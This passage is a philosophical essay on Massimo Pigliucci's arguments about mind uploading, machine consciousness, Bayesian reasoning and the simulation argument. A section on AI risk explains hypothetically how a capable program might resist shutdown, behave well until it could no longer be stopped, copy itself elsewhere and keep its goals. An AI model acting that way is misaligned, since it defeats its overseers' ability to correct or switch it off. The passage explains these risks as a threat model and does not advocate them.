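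The comparison with life is weaker than it looks, because a silicon-based organism would need silicon to form complicated molecules and a computer chip does not. Chalmers also allows for a hybrid, in which the robots leave a neuron's chemical receptors and outlets in place and move only its processing to a computer. The neighbouring cells would then receive the same chemicals as before.

A better objection does not depend on silicon. Engineers can build an artificial heart because they know what a heart is for and can measure whether blood is flowing, but nobody knows which of a neuron's many activities matter for consciousness. If engineers copy all of them, they have built another biological brain, and if they leave some out, they may leave out the ones that matter. Danaher, who is inclined towards functionalism himself, thought Pigliucci's point was well founded, because outside observation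 can't reveal everything about consciousness.

Danaher set out the argument like this:

1. A conscious upload is possible only if we know how to make a functional copy of the brain.
2. We do not know how to make one.
3. So a conscious upload is not possible.

The first premise is false as it stands. In 1800 nobody knew how to build an artificial heart, but artificial hearts were still possible. Our ignorance is a reason to doubt that an upload would be conscious, and a good reason not to risk one's life on uploading, but it doesn't prove that conscious uploads are impossible. Pigliucci was more careful than this reconstruction when he wrote that silicon neurons "might or might not" work.

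### Captain Kirk and the transporter

In *Star Trek*, a transporter takes Captain Kirk apart and assembles an exact duplicate on a planet below. Pigliucci thinks it obvious that Kirk dies every time. If the machine left the original standing on the ship, the man on the planet would plainly be a copy. Destroying the man on the ship cannot turn the copy into him, so an ordinary trip kills Kirk and replaces him with a double. By the same reasoning, destructive uploading would be suicide. Pigliucci knew that some philosophers would find this too simple, and quoted Ludwig Wittgenstein in support of dissolving the problem instead of solving it.

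Danaher complained that Chalmers had already made the same argument. In Chalmers' version, a man called Dave has a nondestructive upload, which leaves BioDave in a biological body and DigiDave in the computer. BioDave seems to be Dave, and so to keep Dave's house and friends. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave lives, it is hard to see how BioDave's death could make him Dave. One possible reply is the closest-continuer theory, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave no longer existed, so whether Dave survived as DigiDave would depend on what happened to somebody else. Chalmers is unsure but leans towards optimism, though he says he would hesitate before undergoing the procedure.

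Danaher's more serious complaint is that Pigliucci ignored gradual uploading. Suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain at a time over several years, and that he survives each operation. Then

Dave₀ = Dave₁, Dave₁ = Dave₂, …, Dave₉₉ = Dave₁₀₀,

and so Dave₀ = Dave₁₀₀, who has no neurons left. The logic is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must say that some single operation killed him. If 1% seems too much, the surgeons can use smaller steps. People already survive the slow replacement of much of the matter in their bodies, and Danaher sees no obvious reason why artificial parts should be different if they do the same work.

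Pigliucci could have answered with an old puzzle from Thomas Hobbes, who imagined sailors replacing a ship's planks one by one while somebody kept the old planks and put them back together. If the surgeons likewise kept Dave's old neurons alive and reassembled them, there would again be two candidates for being Dave, one of them made entirely of the original brain. It would then no longer be obvious that the patient with the artificial brain is Dave.

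Disagreeable Me preferred to say that a person can branch. When an embryo splits to form identical twins, neither twin is the original or the copy. He argued that a nondestructive upload gives Dave two futures, one physical and one virtual, while a destructive upload leaves him with one, as he had before.

Dave cannot be strictly identical to both, because two things identical to a third are identical to each other, and BioDave and DigiDave are two different beings. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which, unlike identity, can hold between one person and two successors. Danaher doubts that this fits the upload, because twins both begin at the split, whereas BioDave was there before it and seems to be the same Dave under a new name.

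A dying person might not care which of them is right. The SelfAwarePatterns blogger would not willingly undergo a fatal scan while healthy, but thought he would on his deathbed, because otherwise nothing of him would continue.

### The charge of dualism

Pigliucci also accused believers in uploading of dualism, the view that the mind is something distinct from the body. He argued that if consciousness depends on biology, anyone who expects it to survive without biology is treating it as a kind of soul.

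Chalmers is indeed a dualist, but a property dualist, as SelfAwarePatterns' *Can consciousness be simulated?* (2022) explains. He believes that physical systems can have experiences that are not themselves physical properties, and he expects such experiences in any system with the right organisation. He does not believe in a separate soul-substance. Most functionalists are not even property dualists. The blogger replied to Pigliucci that uploading needs only the dualism of software and hardware, which everyone who uses a computer accepts, and this reply is enough to defend conscious uploads.

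Survival requires a further assumption. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that a person could be uploaded only if minds were abstract objects, like a novel, rather than particular things, like a single printed copy. There could then be many instances of one person, just as there are many copies of a book. The leading theories of personal identity treat a mind as a particular thing, so if Goldwater is right, they rule out uploading. This is a better version of Pigliucci's charge because it applies to people who don't believe in souls.

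Readers made a similar charge against Pigliucci. He had dismissed philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like us but have no experiences, as physically impossible. Yet he thought a computer might behave like a person and have no experiences. One reader compared this to saying that some creatures lack immortal souls although nobody can detect the difference. Pigliucci could fairly answer that a computer, unlike the usual zombie, is not a physical duplicate of a human being. He can consistently say that identical brains always produce the same mind but that a different machine may not.

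### Language models and his later view

Pigliucci returned to uploading in a debate with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, the futurist Anders Sandberg and the neuroscientist Nadine Dijkstra. The debate, HowTheLightGetsIn's *Consciousness in the clouds*, was about whether talk of uploading was "implausible tech marketing nonsense" or whether people should pursue digital immortality at all costs. IAI published an extract in July 2025 as *Should we upload our consciousness to machines?*. The organisers' summaries include the questions but not his answers, so they provide no evidence that his view has changed. His detailed arguments date from 2013 and 2014, before large language models.

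Some of those arguments fit such models better than others. In 2013 Pigliucci wrote that if a computer passed the Turing test, the credit would belong to its programmer. This fits the man with the rule book, but a language model learns most of what it can do from text, and its programmers could not have written out the rules. Searle's main point still applies, because the model runs as a program on a digital computer. The photosynthesis analogy fits less well, because nobody built the model to simulate a brain.

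For the same reason, Chalmers' replacement argument does not support the claim that language models are conscious. It covers only systems that copy a brain's organisation part by part. A person could consistently believe that an upload of Dave would be conscious and that Claude is not.

Chalmers has other reasons to take the possibility seriously. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* reports that in 2023 Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%. That year, a group that included computer scientist Yoshua Bengio found no obvious technological barrier to conscious AI on a wide range of mainstream theories of consciousness.

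In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a position closer to Pigliucci's. On this view only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Seth does not rule out a conscious machine, but thinks it may have to be more like a living thing than digital computers are. He also allows that life need not be carbon-based, so his doubts about conscious computers do not depend on Pigliucci's comparison of carbon with silicon.

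## AI risk and the reasoning of the LessWrong community

In 2010 Pigliucci debated Yudkowsky on Bloggingheads.tv, a website for video conversations between two people. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The debate was about whether an intelligence explosion is plausible, but much of the conversation was about consciousness. Volunteers produced a transcript, which MIRI's *New Transcript* announced in 2013.

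### Intelligence and consciousness in the debate

According to people who watched their discussion, Yudkowsky argued that a machine that solves problems across a broad enough range of fields is intelligent by definition. Pigliucci answered that such a machine might only be simulating intelligence. He then turned to consciousness and repeatedly said that a simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar.

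Several viewers from Yudkowsky's own forum complained that Pigliucci was conflating intelligence and consciousness. They were hardly neutral, but they were right. If a program "only simulates" finding a fault in a bridge design, the engineers still learn where the fault is. Pigliucci linked the two because they occur together in human beings, the most intelligent creatures we know of. But every animal that flies under its own power flaps its wings, and aeroplanes fly without flapping, so traits that occur together in animals need not occur together in machines.

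Pigliucci himself wrote in September 2013 that intelligence and consciousness are "not at all the same thing". He gave the example of plants, whose leaves follow the sun without any understanding of what is going on. He also thought that intelligence probably depends partly on computing speed, a softer position than he took in 2009. In the VICE interview *Whoa, Dude, We’re Not Inside a Computer Right Now!*, he allowed that AI might one day become smarter than people, though he expected more physical constraints than enthusiasts do.

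This distinction matters because the usual argument for AI risk does not mention consciousness:

1. People will probably build machines that are far better than people at achieving goals.
2. Some of those machines may have goals that conflict with human survival.
3. If they do, people may be unable to stop them.

Suppose a company gives a very capable program the goal of keeping a website running. Switching the program off would interrupt the website, so preventing this would serve the goal. The program could find and carry out a plan to do so without feeling anything. It could be dangerous even if, as a follower of Searle might argue, an unconscious machine has no real goals, just as a heat-seeking missile endangers a pilot without really wanting to hit the aircraft.

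Even if Pigliucci is right that computers will never be conscious, the danger would be the same. The outcome might be worse, because if unconscious machines replaced humanity, there might be nobody left to enjoy what they built.

One viewer reported that Pigliucci also argued that an intelligent machine might examine its goals and decide to change them. The usual reply is that the machine would have to judge the change by the goals it already had. If its only goal were to make paperclips, giving up that goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it would have a reason to keep it. A loving parent would likewise refuse a pill that removed all concern for their children. People do revise their goals, often because some of them conflict, and a machine with conflicting goals might too. But this is reassuring only if there is some reason to expect the new goals to be better for us.

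### Whether people could unplug the machines

In his 2009 talk, Chalmers considered how to keep superhuman machines from driving humanity to extinction. He suggested confining them to a simulated world, or selecting for moral values as the machines evolved inside it. Pigliucci thought it would be easier to "simply unplug the machines". He also wondered how a virtual intelligence could leak into our world, unless it was like a hologram from *Star Trek*.

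A program without a body can still affect the world through people who read its answers and act on them, and a program that gave no answers would be useless to its owners.

The remark about unplugging is partly right, since computers need electricity and people control the supply. The standard reply is that a capable system may act before anyone sees the need to switch it off. If shutdown would defeat its goal, it has a reason to behave well while people can still shut it down. By the time it misbehaves, it might have copies on other computers. People might also be slow to switch off a system that runs hospitals or a power grid, even once they are worried.

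### Whether future people change the case

Pigliucci later criticized some of the moral ideas used to argue for work on existential risk. He wrote *Some thoughts on Effective Altruism*, an essay about a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. In it, he described the Singularity Institute and LessWrong as "nuts and semi-nuts" and called Nick Bostrom a "questionable" thinker. The essay does not discuss whether AI is dangerous, so these insults are weak evidence of his view of the risk.

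Pigliucci's doubts about longtermism are more relevant. Longtermism gives great moral weight to people who do not yet exist, and he asked whether we have duties to future humans, how far into the future those duties extend, and how to balance them against urgent needs today. He regards morality as an outgrowth of instincts for cooperation, and thinks it reasonable to have special duties to the people around us.

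If he is right, extinction is less bad than longtermists believe, because they also count all the people who would never be born. But it would still kill everyone alive. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed all eight billion of us were one in a thousand. The expected number of deaths would be

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000,

without counting a single future person. Those eight billion include one's neighbours and family, so special duties give no reason to ignore the risk.

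Pigliucci could fairly ask where the one-in-a-thousand figure came from. In the essay, he cites policy analyst Pascal-Emmanuel Gobry's warning that reliable estimates are hard to produce for complex problems and long-term scenarios. Producing them is harder for AI risk than for a charity that treats a common disease, because the charity can count its patients.

### Bayes' theorem and quantum mechanics

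People on LessWrong often use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities as evidence arrives, to deal with this sort of uncertainty. Pigliucci complained in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science* (Pigliucci, 2010) that Yudkowsky had misapplied the theorem to quantum mechanics. He accepted the theorem itself, had used Bayesian statistics in his own research, and was sympathetic to Bayesianism as an account of how science works.

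The theorem is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is under one hypothesis as under the other. Suppose a doctor thinks the odds are 1 to 10 that a patient has an infection, and a positive test is 20 times as likely in a patient who has it as in one who doesn't. After a positive test, the odds are 20 to 10, or 2 to 1.

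In quantum mechanics, a wavefunction describes a particle as having a spread of possible positions, but a measurement always finds it in one place. On the Copenhagen interpretation, the wavefunction collapses to a definite value when somebody measures it. On the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, the wavefunction never collapses. Every possible result happens in its own branch of the universe, where an observer sees only that result. Yudkowsky argued passionately for many worlds. Pigliucci favoured neither, because as far as he could tell both were equally compatible with the data.

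If they do predict the same data, every result is as probable on one as on the other, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Somebody who starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of many worlds then gets

4/1 × 1 = 4/1,

and still has odds of 4 to 1 after any number of experiments. Somebody who starts at 1 to 4 doesn't move either. Pigliucci concluded that Bayes' theorem could not settle the dispute.

Pigliucci understood Yudkowsky to argue that scientists should sometimes choose theories for their simplicity or beauty, and that Bayes' theorem required this. He admitted that he might have misread Yudkowsky, since two of the three posts he had read were fictional dialogues. He replied that science tests theories against the world, and that the simpler or more beautiful theory had often been wrong.

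A reader, Ian Pollock, replied that for any scientific theory he could invent five others that fit the same data. Something besides the data has to set the starting odds, and he proposed Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that can generate a given description. On one common rule, a hypothesis loses half its starting probability for every extra bit of program:

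starting probability ∝ 2^(−length in bits).

A theory that needs ten more bits than its rival starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable. The 4 to 1 odds in the example would correspond to a difference of two bits.

Pigliucci also needs some rule that favors simpler theories. Another reader compared ordinary evolution with a version in which God gave our ancestors undetectable souls. Both theories predict the same fossils and genes, and biologists prefer the one without the souls. The reader wanted to show that scientists have always valued simplicity, which supports Pigliucci's view that science and Bayesianism are not in conflict. But it also means that he was too quick to treat simplicity as a matter of taste.

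It is harder to say which interpretation is simpler. Many worlds has vastly more universes but one law fewer, because it has no collapse. Kolmogorov complexity favours short laws, however much they produce. For example, a program that prints every whole number is much shorter than one that prints a particular random number with a million digits. A third reader accepted this, but said that many worlds would win only if its defenders could derive the observed probabilities from the laws they had kept, and he had not yet seen a clear derivation. If they need an extra rule for the probabilities, the program becomes longer and the advantage shrinks. The measure also depends on the programming language, and no general method can calculate it, so it is a poor way to choose between theories of similar complexity.

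The same arithmetic shows why people disagree so much about AI risk. Suppose one person starts with even odds of a catastrophe and another with odds of 1 to 99. Both then see evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first ends up at 75% and the second at about 3%. Both applied the theorem correctly, and most of the gap comes from their starting odds. Nobody has a record of past machine takeovers from which to estimate the right starting odds.

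Pigliucci also pointed out that a person who starts with a probability of exactly zero or one will never change it, whatever the evidence, and he called this "the realm of faith". This applies both to people who are certain that AI will kill us and to people who are certain that it won't.

### Morality and paperclips

Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, was kinder to Yudkowsky. He still considered the Singularity and related ideas "borderline pseudoscience", but thought Yudkowsky had got morality mostly right.

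In the essay Pigliucci was discussing, Yudkowsky imagined three people who find a pie at the same moment, in a place that belongs to nobody. One of them, Zaire, wants all of it. Yudkowsky argued that fairness here is a procedure for dividing the pie equally, so each person should get a third whatever Zaire wants. He also argued that no imaginable change to the physical world could make it right to slaughter babies, so rightness must be a matter of logic, not physics. In his view, a different logical function might rank actions by how many paperclips they produce, but it would not be a function for what is *better*. He concluded that moral judgment is logic "all the way down".

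Pigliucci agreed about the pie but not about the last step. He argued that logic needs axioms, and that neither logic nor physics shows that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. He thought Yudkowsky had just assumed that they are. In Pigliucci's view, the axioms come from biology. Humans are conscious social animals with particular needs, and their moral instincts evolved in response to how group members treated one another. Moral reasoning extends those instincts to circumstances other than those in which they evolved.

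Pigliucci also defended Yudkowsky against LessWrong member Wei Dai, who had argued that morality is not logical because moral arguments are not proofs and other arguments can always call them into question. Pigliucci answered that logic includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where nobody expects a mathematical proof. He added that people also dispute the evidence for evolution, which is no reason to reject it.

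Pollock suspected that Pigliucci and Yudkowsky disagreed less than it seemed. On his reading, Yudkowsky could accept that biology explains why we care about morality rather than paperclips, while denying that biology makes anything right. Similarly, evolution may explain why human beings can count, but 7 would be prime even if nobody had evolved. Pigliucci rejected this sort of reading because he thought morality was a contingent concept for contingent beings and lacked the kind of essence that numbers have.

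Their views have much the same implication for machines, although Pigliucci did not draw it in the post. If human values rest on the biology of social animals, a machine without that biology might not share them, however well it reasons. It could follow a moral argument and still lack the concern for others that the argument starts from. This weakens his suggestion in the debate that a machine might reconsider its goals, because on his own account logic alone would not lead it to human goals.

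The inference is only that a machine might not share our values. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of moral judgments, and people train them further to behave well, so they could acquire something like human values without our evolutionary history. But a model can describe a value accurately without acting on it, as people often do, so good answers to moral questions are limited evidence of how it will behave.

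### The simulation argument

Bostrom published his simulation argument in 2003. It concerns ancestor simulations, which are computer simulations of people like the forebears of whoever runs them, detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious. As Bostrom (2009) restates the conclusion, at least one of these is true:

1. Almost all civilisations at our level die out before they reach technological maturity.
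2. Almost all mature civilisations lose interest in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The reasoning is a matter of counting. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations reach our level, that ten of them survive to maturity, and that each of the ten runs 10,000 simulations with as many people as a real history. There are then 100,000 simulated histories and 1,000 real ones, so

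100,000 ÷ 101,000 ≈ 99%

of all these people are simulated. To avoid this result, one has to suppose that hardly any civilisations survive or that hardly any of the survivors run simulations. If the ten ran only ten simulations between them, the share would fall to about 1%.

Pigliucci called Bostrom's simulation argument "very clever" when VICE interviewed him about Rich Terrile, a NASA scientist who believes that we probably live in a simulation. But Pigliucci said that Bostrom concludes we are probably simulated, which is a stronger claim than the argument allows. The argument leaves open that humanity will die out before it can run such simulations, which would be an existential catastrophe, or that our descendants will have better things to do.

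He also called belief in a simulation a "religion for nerds", with the programmer in the place of God. Marcelo Gleiser similarly complains in *Why Reality Is Not a Video Game* that blaming powers beyond us for the state of the world is a way of avoiding responsibility. They may both be right about why the idea is popular, but that doesn't show which of the three possibilities is false.

Pigliucci's first real objection is that nobody can test whether we are in a simulation. Evidence bears more directly on the argument's premises. Bostrom's *The Simulation Argument FAQ* bases the assumption about future computing power on current theories of the physical limits of computation. Anyone who rejects this evidence because the physics of a simulation might differ from the physics outside it has already allowed that we may be simulated. Future events could also count for or against the argument.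 If our descendants began running ancestor simulations in large numbers, the first two possibilities would look much less likely.

Pigliucci's other objection is to substrate independence, which Bostrom assumes. He sides with Searle, who regards having a mind as a biological activity like breathing. If that is right, simulated people have no experiences, and Bostrom's argument fails because civilisations could survive and run billions of simulations without adding a single person with experiences like ours.

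In the same interview, however, he granted that a machine like Turing's could compute nearly everything in the universe, in a broad sense of "computable". If that includes brains, simulated people would behave as we do, and some would insist that they were conscious and therefore not simulated. Pigliucci has to say that they would be wrong, even though we are right when we say the same thing. His position is consistent, but it depends entirely on his view of consciousness, which he told VICE was the minority view.

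Someone who finds his view likely but not certain can't dismiss the argument altogether. Suppose she gives substrate independence a 20% chance, and thinks that if it is true there is an even chance that enough civilisations survive and run simulations. Her probability of being simulated is then roughly

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.99 ≈ 0.1,

or about one in ten. To bring it close to zero, Pigliucci would have to show that a computer could not support a conscious mind, and he has said only that nobody has shown that it could.
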